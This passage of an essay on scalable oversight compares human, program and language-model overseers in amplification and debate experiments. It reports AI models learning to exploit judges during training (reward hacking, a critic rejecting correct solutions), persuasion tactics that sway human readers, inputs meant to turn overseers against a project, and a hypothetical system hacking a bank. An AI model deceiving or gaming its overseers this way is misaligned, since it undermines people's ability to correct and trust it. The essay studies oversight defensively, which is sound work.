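The other side's speeches stayed the same. Sometimes the truthful side used the tactic and sometimes the other side did.

Among the 369 readers whose answers the researchers kept, the tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, so a side won about 17 points more often when it used a tactic than when its opponent did. The study had too few readers to establish that any one tactic worked by itself. Only 30% of readers could say afterwards which side had used a tactic. They picked that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

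Readers were also right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This gap is harder to interpret because the truthful side spoke first in two of the four stories and second in the other two, so differences between the stories may explain some of it.

Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if the tactic changed the verdict of at least one of six language models and moved none of them the other way. This test would have excluded tactics that fool people but not models, so the study may have missed some of the most important ones for human overseers.

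A false statement that the overseer already believes may be even harder to correct. Irving and colleagues worried that the honest debater's reply might rest on premises that both AI systems accept but the person doesn't. The COVID-19 experiment fits this concern, since debate improved accuracy over consultancy by 15.2 points among people with mainstream views but only 4.7 points among sceptics.

In amplification, a convincing false answer becomes more dangerous as it moves up the tree. The overseer who accepts it can see the argument for it, including any jargon or gaps in the evidence that might arouse suspicion, but the next overseer may see only the conclusion, such as "the new signals will halve delays".

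A program that reads only symbols can't be swayed by style, but a language model can. Some language models also favour longer answers or the side that speaks first. People have similar weaknesses, but the same argument won't necessarily work on both a model and a person.

### Training finds the overseer's faults

The overseer's mistakes described so far are accidental, but training can teach X to exploit them. Suppose there are a hundred ways to argue for a transit design, and the overseer judges 99 of them fairly but always approves the hundredth, even when the design is bad. If X picked its arguments at random, this fault would affect 1% of verdicts. But if X is rewarded for approval, it will try many arguments, learn that the hundredth always works, and use it more and more. Most of the verdicts may then be worthless, even though the overseer hasn't changed.

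This problem is less severe when X is trained only to copy the team's answers, as in the 2018 experiments, because X is then not rewarded for finding answers that please the overseer. However, many important applications would probably use rewards.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) cites a study by Wen and others as evidence that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead their human evaluators on complex tasks. In the paper's experiment, training models to win debates made the judge about 4 points more accurate, while training a single consultant to persuade the judge brought no such improvement.

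Even choosing among a model's answers can be enough to mislead a judge. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* describes a test on ten programming problems in which a model wrote up to 20 solutions and the experimenters kept the one the judge liked best. As the number of solutions increased, the judge approved the chosen one more often, even though it was correct less often. Adding a critic removed this effect, but ten problems are too few to say how reliably.

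Full training gives the model far more opportunity to find a fault. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model supplies the rewards. According to the team's summary, a model trained without an opposing debater learned to exploit the judge in every set-up they tried, and debate reduced the problem. When the researchers weakened the judge, its verdicts became less reliable during training, but letting the first debater answer its critic made up for much of the loss.

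Debate can also give models new ways to exploit the judge. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, trained one model to propose solutions to mathematics problems and another to criticise them. The critic learned to win by arguing that correct solutions were wrong, and the judge rejected more and more of them. This exploitation also developed with a stronger judge, but more slowly. The proposed solutions still became more accurate, so measuring only their quality would have missed the problem.

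Training against model judges in these experiments exposed the faults of a particular model. A person might quickly tire of a critic that condemns everything and start to ignore it. The same person might fall for a tactic that never worked on the model, and training against the model wouldn't reward X for finding that tactic. The overseer predictor, H', has the same limitation. If X is trained for the approval of H', it can exploit the predictor's errors about the person as well as the person's own faults that H' has copied.

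UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the difficulty more exactly. It starts from the assumption that the overseer is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions:

P(H is wrong about x) ≤ ε, for questions x drawn from a distribution μ

The problem is the choice of μ, which sets how common each kind of question is. An experimenter might find that a planner gets 1% of ordinary questions wrong, but trained debaters could steer their arguments towards the questions it gets wrong. If those made up half of the questions that reached the planner, it would get half of its questions wrong, even though its error rate on ordinary questions was still 1%.

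The post proposes letting the debater who disputes a claim overrule the overseer on up to a fraction ε of questions. The claim then has to hold up even if the overseer was wrong on the questions that matter most to it. Commenters objected that nobody can measure ε directly without correct answers, and that the questions relevant to any one claim may be such a small fraction of the total that the debater could overrule all of them. In reply to the first objection, the post's author suggested getting better answers from larger teams with more time, or raising ε until the system stopped making useful progress and then lowering it slightly.

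Voudouris, Witte and Akata also warned in 2026 that systematic errors by a judge could let dishonest debaters win. According to Carro and colleagues, the three argue that juries made up of different kinds of judges might reduce the risk. A dishonest debater would then need a tactic that works on several judges, which should be harder to find unless the judges share the same fault.

### Are most of these errors harmless?

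Christiano thinks that most overseer errors are not a serious danger. He was responding to a worry that overseers might have their own motives or do sloppy work, and that X would learn from this. He pointed out that H would be a managed process rather than one isolated person. Contractors would discuss difficult cases, supervisors would monitor and coach them, and someone would investigate when a model kept producing strange outputs.

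His more general argument is that the whole tree would become dangerous, in his sense, only if it started pursuing some harmful goal on a large scale. He accepts that overseers' errors can easily be worse than random noise. But a planner who underestimates costs, or skips a subquestion because they are tired, doesn't give the tree such a goal. Most errors would make its answers worse without making it act against anyone.

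This is a good reply to fears about tiredness and ordinary slips, and up to a point it also applies to a misunderstanding that all the overseers share. If every overseer has the wrong theory of how sentences work, the translation will be bad and a reader will probably complain. Christiano suggests storing such failures as experience the system can consult in later decisions. He aims for amplification to make fewer errors than a system trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, so it needn't correct them in the same way.

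The transit planners' mistaken assumption about new roads is harder to dismiss. It doesn't give the system a harmful goal either, so it may be harmless in Christiano's sense. But the city would still build the wrong network, and evidence of the mistake might take ten years to appear. Better supervision wouldn't help if the supervisors had learned the same assumption.

Christiano also makes an exception for answers that training has optimised heavily. He thinks the main question is whether such answers could lead H to behave badly, and expects they would be hard for any human to handle. If the planners all share a mistaken assumption and X is rewarded for designs they approve, training will lead X to favour the designs that look best under that assumption. Those may be the designs that would fill with traffic soonest, and no planner in the tree would know to object.

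## What may be inferred from a result obtained with a stand-in?

An amplification experiment can succeed with a stand-in and fail with people, but the reverse can also happen, because a weak model may be unable to use help that would benefit a person. How far a result applies to people depends on the kind of stand-in and on whether the experiment succeeded.

| Result | What it supports | What else must be true for it to apply to people |
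|---|---|---|
| Success with an errorless program | The learner, X, can build up from easy questions to hard ones when every split is correct | People split real questions well, and consistently enough for a model to imitate them |
| Failure with an errorless program | The training step is at fault, for a model of that size | People would not find a split that is easier to learn from, or catch X's mistakes |
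| Success with a weak language model | The method helps one kind of limited overseer | People have similar limits and use the help in a similar way |
| Failure with a weak language model | Either the method or the stand-in is at fault | The model failed for a reason that also applies to people |

### A program that makes no errors

The 2018 puzzles are the main example of success with an errorless program. Amplification with people requires, among other things, that people can split real questions and that X can learn from the answers they build up. The puzzles are evidence only about whether X can learn. Someone who gave each requirement an independent 50% chance of being met would start with a 25% chance of both. Further successes with programs might raise the chance that X can learn to 95%, and the chance of both to about 48%. No number of puzzles could raise the chance of both above 50%,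 because they don't change the chance that people can split the questions.

If X failed to learn from a program that makes no errors, the model might be too small, or it might have trained too little or on the wrong mix of questions. Christiano and colleagues' comparison with supervised learning helps identify the cause. If the same kind of model also fails when it trains on correct answers, it probably can't do the task at that size. If it succeeds, the problem is in learning from answers that it helped to produce. The 2018 learner was tiny by current standards, with six layers to read the data and three to answer questions, so a failure at that size would be weak evidence about a modern language model.

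The program's rule can also cause a failure even when the rule is correct. To find a 63rd power, the overseer, H, could apply σ once and ask X for the 62nd power of the result, instead of halving the exponent. This takes 62 rounds of learning instead of five. If X copied every error in its training answers and added new ones 1% of the time in each round, it would get about 54% of 63rd powers right this way, compared with about 73% by halving.

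If amplification fails with a program that makes no errors, that is discouraging for amplification with people, but it doesn't rule out success. People might find a way of splitting questions that is easier to learn from than the programmer's. They might also question an absurd subanswer, such as a metro line that costs $2 to build, where a program would pass it on.

### A weak language model

Debate helped three of the five weak judges that Elasky and colleagues tested. This shows that debate can help an overseer who has the same limits as those three, on similar tasks. It leaves open whether debate would help people. Social scientists face a similar problem when they use language models in place of human participants. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) draws on work by Ludwig and others to set out two conditions for treating a model's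 answers as if people had given them.

One condition is that the model's training data must not contain the test material. Otherwise the model might resemble people on familiar questions but not on new ones. The other is that the model's errors must not depend on whatever the researcher is comparing. For an oversight method, the comparison is between judges with and without its help. If "error" means the model's accuracy minus people's accuracy, then

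benefit to the model = benefit to people + (error with help − error without help)

In Khan and colleagues' experiment with science-fiction stories, using a model as the judge gave the correct benefit for debate but not for consultancy. The model scored 12 points below people both without help and after debate, so the two errors cancelled. After consultancy it scored 24 points below people, so its results understated the benefit of consultancy by 12 points. Nobody could have known which figure to trust without testing people as well. Hullman and colleagues remark that a researcher who could be sure of the second condition would no longer need the simulation.

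Close agreement with people is not enough to meet this condition. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model's labels matched people's 90% of the time, but an estimate based on those labels was off by roughly 30%. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

Models can also show effects that people don't. Cui and others compared language models with the human participants in 156 psychology and management studies. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced statistically significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. Each figure is the highest among several models. A positive result from a model with both rates would be about equally likely whether or not people showed the effect, so it would be almost no evidence about people.

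A failure is harder to interpret. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people but had mixed effects on weaker models, so an experimenter who had tested only the models might have given up on debate too soon. Knowing why the stand-in failed helps. One judge in Elasky and colleagues' experiments relied on a line of code that didn't exist to dismiss a correct objection. A human programmer would probably have looked for the line. But the critic in that pair was little or no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and a critic no better than a person at this would probably not help the person either.

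### Why the 2018 paper wanted a person

A stand-in may split questions as well as people do and still not serve the main purpose of having a person. Christiano and colleagues wrote that a human must take part because "there is no external objective to guide learning". A good answer to the transit question is whatever H would conclude after choosing the subquestions and weighing the subanswers.

The sample breakdown of the transit question includes a branch on how to weigh immediate costs against distant ones. It covers interest rates, the returns on other uses of the money, and how much we care about the future for its own sake. Economists can estimate the first two, but the last is a value judgement, and it can determine which design is chosen. For example, one design might cost $2 billion to build and $100 million a year to run for 30 years, while another costs $4 billion to build and almost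 nothing to run. An overseer who counts future costs in full would put the first design at $5 billion and prefer the second. One who discounts future costs by 5% a year would put the first at about $3.5 billion and prefer it.

Two overseers can disagree about which design is cheaper without either making a mistake, because the answer depends on the discount rate they choose. In amplification, H chooses the rate while combining the subanswers, and X learns that choice along with the arithmetic. With a different overseer, X would train towards a different goal.

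Christiano and colleagues add that if an outside measure of quality existed, no human would need to propose how to break down a task, because an AI could search for whatever method scored best. All five of their puzzles have such a measure. In the sixth-power example, the correct value of σ⁶(1) is 4, whatever an overseer concludes. An experiment that uses a program as the overseer on tasks like these can't test whether people's choices contain a good objective, or whether X would learn it.

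The experiments tested part of the argument. X never saw the correct answers, so it had to learn each task from how H split questions and combined the answers. Christiano and colleagues present this as their advance over methods such as AlphaZero's, which use search to optimize an external score. An experimenter could go further by programming H with an arbitrary preference, such as a 5% discount rate, and checking whether X applies it to new questions. That would test whether X can learn an overseer's values, but only values simple and consistent enough to write in a line of code.

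### Is the stand-in the real overseer?

A defender of stand-ins could reply that people might do little of the work in a real system either. The overseer predictor, H', already makes most of the decisions in the 2018 design, and Hubinger would let the learner take H's place some of the time. Wei Dai asked Christiano whether amplification would need a human at all if researchers could write a correct but very slow algorithm for reasoning. Christiano answered that amplification could then be the way to make that algorithm fast enough to compete with other AI systems.

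In *Universality and security amplification*, Paul Christiano writes that if amplification works well, there is about a 50% chance that it will use an explicit core of reasoning that researchers understand, and a 50% chance that it will use a messy one learned from people. If the core is explicit, a hand-written program standing in for the human overseer is a small version of the real overseer.

William Saunders, who worked with Evans and Stuhlmüller on their 2019 project ideas, offers three pictures of who might answer the questions in HCH, the idealised tree of people:

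- **A hired worker.** Bob sees one question, thinks briefly, and either answers it or sends subquestions to other workers. We might trust the system because Bob means well and reasons like a person, and because others can read the messages.
- **A lookup table.** A safety research team led by Alice writes down 100 million questions. For each one, it lists the subquestions to ask and writes simple code to combine the answers. No person takes part after that.
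- **A worker who follows a manual.** Alice's team writes a manual on splitting questions, tests it on people like Bob, and monitors his work. Bob is there only because the full table would be too long to write. Saunders compares him with a translator, who can produce the German for any ten-word English sentence although nobody could list them all.

Saunders thinks the hired worker's good intentions are not enough reason to trust the system, because a large group of well-meaning workers could still hand control to an unsafe process. In Christiano's example, a worker asks "What does the user want?" and then "What behavior is best according to those values?" Both questions look harmless, but the first answer is only a guess, and a system that does whatever is best according to that guess has a reason to stop the user from correcting it. Christiano says the overseer has to understand this danger,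 and that "being sensible" won't be enough. He later suggested asking what to do given that the first answer is only a best guess about the user's values. A worker would probably need something like Alice's manual to know how that question differs from the original one.

### Whole questions or small pieces

Saunders also distinguishes overseers by how much they can read. A high-bandwidth overseer has 15 minutes to a day for each question and can look at as much of the material as time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer can receive only a limited set of short messages, and passes anything longer to other copies without reading it.

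Christiano uses small pieces for security. He calls an input an attack if it makes an overseer stop cooperating, as a clever argument for sabotaging the project might. A vote among ten copies of the same person wouldn't help, because the argument would persuade all ten. But a message may be too short to contain such an argument. Christiano would feel fairly safe with 10⁸ possible messages and unsafe with 10³⁰. According to Saunders, these numbers correspond to about 10 and 38 words of typical English. Ought's idea of limiting people to perhaps 400 characters, or roughly 70 words, would therefore allow far more than Christiano considered safe.

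People could also test a set of messages this small. Christiano estimates that one person could check about 200,000 a year at 30 seconds each, so ten people would need 50 years to check 10⁸. He expects that picking out suspicious messages would reveal attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often, which would cut the time to between five years and three weeks.

If an overseer can receive only a limited set of messages, someone could record a person's reply to each one and use the table of replies instead. The table would keep everything the overseer contributes. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that an amplified lookup table could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth people could do it. The 2018 programs are a weaker substitute because they contain a programmer's rules for five puzzles and no human replies about the world.

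Saunders warns against confusing the reasons for optimism about overseers who see whole questions with the reasons for optimism about overseers who see small pieces. People who see whole questions can use common sense, but an attack that persuades one of them could spread to the others. Christiano's confidence in amplification mostly concerns overseers who see small pieces, and they may not be able to use common sense in the same way.

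### What people know but can't explain

Christiano illustrates the loss with translation, an example he credits to Wei Dai. A translator who learned French from many examples may be able to use that knowledge only by reading a whole sentence, so the translation gets worse if nobody does. After enough rounds of splitting the task, the system may have no knowledge of French and only be able to recommend a dictionary. Christiano accepts this, but hopes that enough copies of such an "impoverished overseer" could still learn what they need from outside sources, including human experts.

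In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai argues that the same loss affects an overseer's corrigibility, which here means roughly the ability to be helpful and keep the user in control. People understand requests, and guess what the user would object to, by considering the whole situation. An overseer who sees only small pieces would read requests too literally and often miss ambiguities. When asked to make some money, for example, the system might hack into a bank because it didn't know the user would consider that wrong.

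If the system must first learn common sense from outside sources, Dai sees no clear advantage over ordinary machine learning for the same purpose. Learning from outside experts also brings back the original problem, because showing them large pieces of a task risks exposing them to an attack, while showing them small pieces leaves much of their knowledge unused.

Christiano replied that hacking the bank would be a failure of competence that the system could probably avoid. He wants a guarantee only that the system won't deliberately undermine the user's control, and he expects it to get better at understanding people as amplification continues. But he granted that Dai's objection was reasonable, though not decisive. The objection seems especially strong for the transit question, where an overseer has to know what residents mean by a "good" service before splitting the question.

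The objection also affects which experiments are relevant. A program that solves a puzzle one lookup at a time may match an overseer who sees only small pieces more closely than a person who can read everything would.

### Rulebooks and models in current training

Outside amplification, models already do much of the judging in training. Lambert estimates in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one human preference judgement in 2026 costs about $1 or more, while a model's costs less than a cent. He describes research in which the best results came from sending the hardest comparisons to people and most of the rest to a model. Leading companies still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage, so models haven't fully replaced people.

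Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisier but less biased than preferences from models. If that is right, model overseers have the worse kind of error for amplification, because training can average out noise, but X learns the bias.

Anthropic has its model Claude rank possible responses using a constitution, a document describing how the company wants Claude to behave. The rankings can help train later versions of Claude. An earlier constitution was a list of separate principles. The one published in January 2026 explains the reasons behind them, because Anthropic wants the model to apply broad principles in new situations instead of following rules mechanically. The change resembles a move from Saunders's lookup table towards his manual, with a model in Bob's place.

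*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses a more rigid rulebook, a checklist against which a language model marks each response. The combined mark becomes the reward. This worked better than asking a model for a single rating on a fixed scale. The method also resembles the overseer's job, since someone has to split the judgement into criteria and decide how to combine the marks.

In systems like these, the model judge isn't standing in for anyone. A developer who plans to train with a weak model as judge can therefore use results like those of Elasky and colleagues without assuming anything about human judges.

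Replacing people with a program or language model gives up an important argument for the safety of amplification. Hubinger hopes HCH will be safe because it consists entirely of people, whose behaviour developers can control. Developers should then be able to ensure that people direct all of the system's search for better answers. If a rulebook or a model replaces those people, safety depends on whoever wrote the rulebook or trained the model.

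A critic of Saunders's lookup table similarly argued that it lost part of amplification's appeal, which was that a system that reasons as people do might cope with problems its designers hadn't foreseen. With a table, the researchers have to notice and solve every critical problem in advance. Saunders partly agreed. He replied that the team could add misspelt versions of every question and a thousand sanity checks, and that a worker with a manual could notice a typo nobody had listed, though a worker who saw only small pieces would notice much less.

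*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a 2026 survey, describes the rewards from specialised model judges as still "human-grounded", because medical records, conversations and the standards in a rubric determine what the judges learn to reward. Human values can enter through a rulebook, so the objective doesn't require a person at every step. But the people who write the rulebook have to get the values right for cases they haven't seen.

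For example, a rubric for transit designs might give 5 points for punctuality, 3 for staying within budget and 3 for serving poorer neighbourhoods. A design that succeeds only on punctuality would score 5 and lose to one that succeeds only on the other two, which would score 6. If the rubric gave 1 point for staying within budget instead of 3, the punctual design would win by 5 to 4. The city would get a different transit system even if the judge marked every item correctly in both cases.

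## How can people be brought back in, and at what cost?

Unlike someone who writes a rubric once, an overseer in amplification has to keep working throughout training. In the 2018 experiments, the shortest-path puzzle needed 24,000 calls to the overseer, H. At two minutes a decision and $20 an hour, a person would take 800 hours to answer them and earn $16,000. All five puzzles together needed 67,000 calls, which would take about 2,230 hours, or more than a year of full-time work, and cost about $45,000 in wages.

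An AI company could easily afford this. Ought's participants worked more than 150 hours a week in 2019, so they could have finished the shortest-path puzzle in under six weeks. But two minutes per call is a guess, and is probably too low for real questions. The freelancers who checked GPT-4's answers for Recchia and colleagues spent about 20 minutes on each, and at that pace the 24,000 calls would take 8,000 hours. Having three people vote on every decision would triple the total. Christiano and colleagues also expected realistic tasks to need many more calls than the puzzles did.

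The work is also hard to schedule because people have to keep supplying transcripts to the overseer predictor, H', while the learner, X, trains. If a shortest-path run lasted 24 hours, about 33 people would have to be working at a time. Researchers could pause training while a smaller group caught up, but the run would then take weeks.

Experimenters therefore have good reason to use people sparingly. They can develop a method on stand-ins and then check it with people, as Dubois and colleagues did for AlpacaFarm. For amplification, the check needs questions that the overseer can't answer alone but whose answers the experimenter can still grade.

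### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed a design of this kind in 2021, called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. The non-experts know less about the subject than the model does, and the experts can judge its answers reliably. The non-experts try to get good work out of the model without help from the experts, who mark the results at the end.

In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model that has read a lot of good research and a lot of nonsense. They are not allowed to consult doctors or the medical literature. Doctors then evaluate the advice, and if they find it unreliable, the researchers change the method and try again. The researchers want a method reliable enough to use without the doctors' evaluation, because there will be no experts to consult on tasks beyond human ability.

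In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version that used published answers in place of the experts. Some of their multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions. The rest came from QuALITY, a reading test on stories of about 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes for each of those questions. They could talk to a chat model with 52 billion parameters, which would be very weak by current standards.

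| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On both tests, the person and the model together beat the model alone by about 10 points, the kind of gain amplification needs. Some participants used methods that resembled amplification, such as asking for definitions and single facts before asking about the question as a whole. Some also asked the model about each of the four options in a separate true-or-false question, and cleared the conversation each time so that earlier replies couldn't influence the next one.

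The experiment was small, with five people on each test. Bowman and colleagues left out one person from each group whose score without help (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY) was far above the model's. Sandwiching requires people who do worse than the model on their own, but leaving these two out also made it harder to see cases where the model's help was useless. Participants also learned the correct answer after each question, which no overseer of a real task could. This feedback probably made little difference, because their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves.

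### What the participants already knew

Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the transcripts. On the MMLU questions, participants who answered correctly had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest when participants sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they already knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest, which may explain some of the gain.

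The message counts are weak evidence by themselves. People would naturally ask more about the harder questions, even if asking helped them. But a rough calculation shows that this strategy could account for the whole gain on MMLU. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options will score about 57%, as the participants did alone. The model also scored 57.2% when it answered directly, without examples or written reasoning. If the person takes the model's answer on everything they don't know, and the model does as well on those questions as on the others, the score is

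0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.756

The participants scored 75.4%. The close match is partly luck, since people are sometimes wrong about what they know, but it means the overall score can't show whether anyone noticed a mistake by the model.

The strategy works only while the person knows things the model doesn't. In the extended version of their paper, Recchia and colleagues point out that this advantage shrinks as models improve. Once the model knows everything the person knows, the pair will score the same as the model alone.

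The reading test is better evidence that questioning helped. Participants had probably never read the stories, and the reanalysis found no link between the number of messages and accuracy on this test. Participants often asked the model for a quotation and looked for it in the text, so they could check what the model told them.

A much larger experiment shows why the distinction between checking and deferring matters with recent models. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* reports 35,613 judgements by 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan is safe. Groups of three people, voting without help, were right 62.5% of the time. Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time, often on different questions. Someone who always knew whether to believe the group or the model would have been right 78.0% of the time.

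In one version of the experiment, Google's Gemini split each question into subtasks, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to a person. People's overall accuracy rose slightly, to 64.5%, but on the questions that Gemini got wrong alone, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. This may be because people had too little to do. On a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini answered 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

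The researchers caution that this wasn't a controlled comparison, so the help may not have caused the whole drop. Still, the overall score alone would have made the method look like a small success, even though people were correcting far fewer of the model's errors. Amplification experiments should therefore report H's accuracy separately for the subanswers X gets right and those it gets wrong.

### A model judges everything and people judge a sample

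Sandwiching needs a person for every judgement. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) describes a cheaper design in which a model judges every item and people judge a random sample of them. Comparing the human and model judgements on that sample shows how far to correct the model's average.

Suppose an experimenter wants to know how many of 5,000 sets of subquestions a person would find good enough to use. A language model approves 70% of them. In a random sample of 200, people approve 8 points fewer than the model does, so the estimate for all 5,000 is 62%. In general, the simplest version of the design, known as the difference estimator, is

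average of the model's judgements on all N items + average of (human − model) on the n items that people also judged

Its variance, which measures how much the estimate would change from one sample to another, is approximately

Var(model)/N + Var(human − model)/n

Model judgements are cheap, so N can be large enough to make Var(model)/N tiny. Var(human − model)/n is small if people and the model usually agree.

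To see what this saves, count each approval as 1 and each rejection as 0, and suppose that people and the model each approve half of the items. A single judgement then has a variance of 0.25. If they disagree on 10% of items, equally often in each direction, the difference between them has a variance of 0.10. With 5,000 model judgements and 200 human ones, the variance of the estimate is

0.25/5,000 + 0.10/200 = 0.00055

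Without the model, people would have to make about 455 judgements (0.25/0.00055) to be as precise. At two minutes per judgement, that would take them about 15 hours, of which the model saves about eight and a half.

The saving disappears if disagreement reaches about 24%, and beyond that point the model makes the estimate worse. With unlimited model judgements, the limit is 25%. Kim's full method avoids this problem by working out how well the model's judgements predict people's and relying on them less when they predict poorly. If R² is the share of the variation in people's judgements that the model can predict, n human judgements are worth n* of them, where

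1/n* = (1/N) × [1 + (N/n − 1)(1 − R²)]

Applied to the same example, the two methods give these results:

| Disagreement between people and the model | Value of 200 human judgements with the difference estimator | Value with Kim's full method |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 833 | 899 |
| 10% | 455 | 519 |
| 25% | 192 | 263 |
| 40% | 122 | 208 |

Even a poor model judge therefore does no harm if the experimenter knows how poor it is. Kim warns that a small pilot study can overestimate R², in which case the experimenter will collect too few human judgements.

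People can also save time by concentrating on items where the model is unreliable. In one of Kim's examples, R² is 0.8 for half of 1,000 items and 0.3 for the other half, and the experimenter wants the precision of 200 human judgements. The most efficient plan needs 33 human judgements on the predictable items and 61 on the others, 94 in total. A plan that assigns most of the human judgements to the predictable items needs 195. For the transit question, people might check a few of the subquestions about construction costs and many more of those about what residents would accept.

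This design measures averages, whereas X trains on individual answers. An experimenter who learns that a model overseer's approval rate for sets of subquestions is 8 points too high still doesn't know which sets it wrongly approved, so they can't use the result to clean up the training data. The result is more useful for deciding whether to keep using the stand-in. The experimenter would also have to draw new samples as X changes, especially if X trains for reward and learns to exploit the model's faults. Kim's method also takes people's judgements as the standard, so it can't correct a mistake that people share.

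### Code debates with people who can't program

Experiments with people face obstacles besides money. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes an experiment that researchers at New York University dropped after two pilots. They wanted judges who knew far less than the debaters, as would be the case if AI systems came to understand things that no person does, so they hired five people with no programming experience. Each judge saw a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and had to pick the correct output after questioning either two debaters or a single consultant. The judges could also use a search engine.

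In each pilot, the judges were right in 8 of 10 debates. They were right in all 10 consultancies in the first pilot and 9 of 10 in the second. The samples are too small to show whether debate or consultancy works better, but consultants who argued for wrong answers rarely fooled the judges.

The models were bad at arguing for wrong answers. One program counted the sentences beginning with "I" in the input "Hello world", so the correct answer was 0. GPT-4 Turbo defended the answer 1 by appealing to the program's "metaphorical" logic, and the judge rejected the argument. Claude 3 Opus refused to take part if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone, and on easy questions it sometimes switched sides and argued for the right answer. When the researchers used harder questions, there were fewer refusals, but the honest debaters made more mistakes.

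In the first pilot, both wrong verdicts after debates were about the same program. It closely resembles a standard program for writing a number in another base, which would turn 8 into 22 in base 3. But as printed in the post, it subtracts the base where the standard program divides by it, so it returns 222. A person who can't program is unlikely to notice this unless a debater points to the line.

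The judges also made little use of the search engine. Some typed only the name of a variable, which a programmer would know has no meaning outside that program. This worried the researchers because, without outside facts, a capable liar could invent rules for the programming language and stick to them.

The post's author doesn't count any of this against debate, because the experiment lacked the persuasive liars it needed. The suggested remedy is to train models specifically to mislead. Amplification experiments could begin without such models, because X makes plenty of unintentional mistakes early in training. But testing whether a human overseer can resist a misleading X would require them.

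The researchers also considered an automated judge. It would have had to reason like an intelligent person who knows nothing about programming, but a model that judges arguments well probably knows how to program. Suitable human judges were easier to find for this experiment than a suitable automated one. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) has since examined more broadly how far open-ended debate can help an overseer.

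### Questions with marked errors

Good test questions are also scarce. Elasky and colleagues abandoned several collections because too many of the listed answers were wrong. One was APPS, the source of the harder questions in the New York pilots. They had trouble with others because their models already answered nearly everything correctly. Wrong answer keys are especially harmful when people are the overseers, because they waste expensive judgements and can make a careful person appear to have made mistakes.

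*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five collections of worked solutions in which experts have marked the errors. The collections cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. The science collection has 382 usable solutions to very hard questions. Some are correct, and experts deliberately wrote errors into the others.

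With these marks, an experimenter can check whether an overseer who rejects a solution has found the real error. To test this, part of the programming collection contains arguments that correctly call a program wrong but blame the wrong part of it. An overseer who accepts such an argument reaches the right verdict without learning where the program fails. In amplification, that overseer would probably ask the wrong subquestions next time, and H' would learn to generate them too.

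An experimenter could also use the marked solutions to choose stand-ins. Models vary in how well they find the errors, so one that does badly on a collection can oversee another that does well. The human overseers can then work on the same solutions.

### One puzzle, three overseers

Carro and colleagues had people and models judge the same kind of debates. A similar experiment on amplification could put a program, a language model and people in H's place and have each split the same questions. The 2018 shortest-path puzzle would be a good place to start, because the program already exists and there is more than one sensible way to split the question.

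The puzzle could be presented to people as a made-up railway with 64 stations and one-way lines. Every question would use a new random network, so a language model couldn't know the answer from its training data. No overseer would see the map, but each could make the same lookups and ask X the same questions as the 2018 program, with the same limit on requests.

The program would follow its 2018 rule. The language model and the people would get the same written instructions, and the people would have an hour to practise. Half of the people, and the model in half of its runs, would also get the program's rule in plain words. If they did well only with the rule, the hard part would be finding a way to split the question.

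In the first stage, the experimenter would freeze X partway through training, when it got perhaps 80% of distances right, and give every overseer the same 200 questions. Each question would have two versions, one in which X answers the subquestions and one in which the computer answers them correctly. No overseer would see both versions of the same question.

| Measurement | What it would show |
|---|---|
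| Accuracy when every subanswer is correct | Whether the overseer can split questions and combine the answers |
| Accuracy with X's answers, compared with X alone | Whether the team is better than X, as amplification requires |
| Share of X's wrong answers that the overseer catches, and share of its right answers that the overseer rejects | Whether the overseer defers too much or too little |
| Overlap between the mistakes of the person, the model and X, adjusted for chance | Whether the language model fails on the same questions as people do |
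| Accuracy of an H' trained on each overseer's transcripts, tested on new questions | Whether the overseer is consistent enough to imitate |
| Time and cost per decision | How large an experiment with people could be |

Suppose people scored 95% when every subanswer was correct, but only 78% when the subanswers came from X, the model being trained, which scores 80% alone. They would be good at splitting questions but bad at catching X's mistakes, and training X on their answers would make it worse. A language model overseer might also score 78% with X, but because it splits questions badly. The two overseers would then need different remedies despite having the same score.

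The program's rule takes about five decisions per question. If people also made five and spent two minutes on each, they would need about 67 hours to answer both versions of the 200 questions. A second group, given the rule, would bring the total to 133 hours, or about $2,700 in wages at $20 an hour. With 200 questions, a score near 80% would have a margin of error of about 6 points, and somewhat more if each person answered many of the questions.

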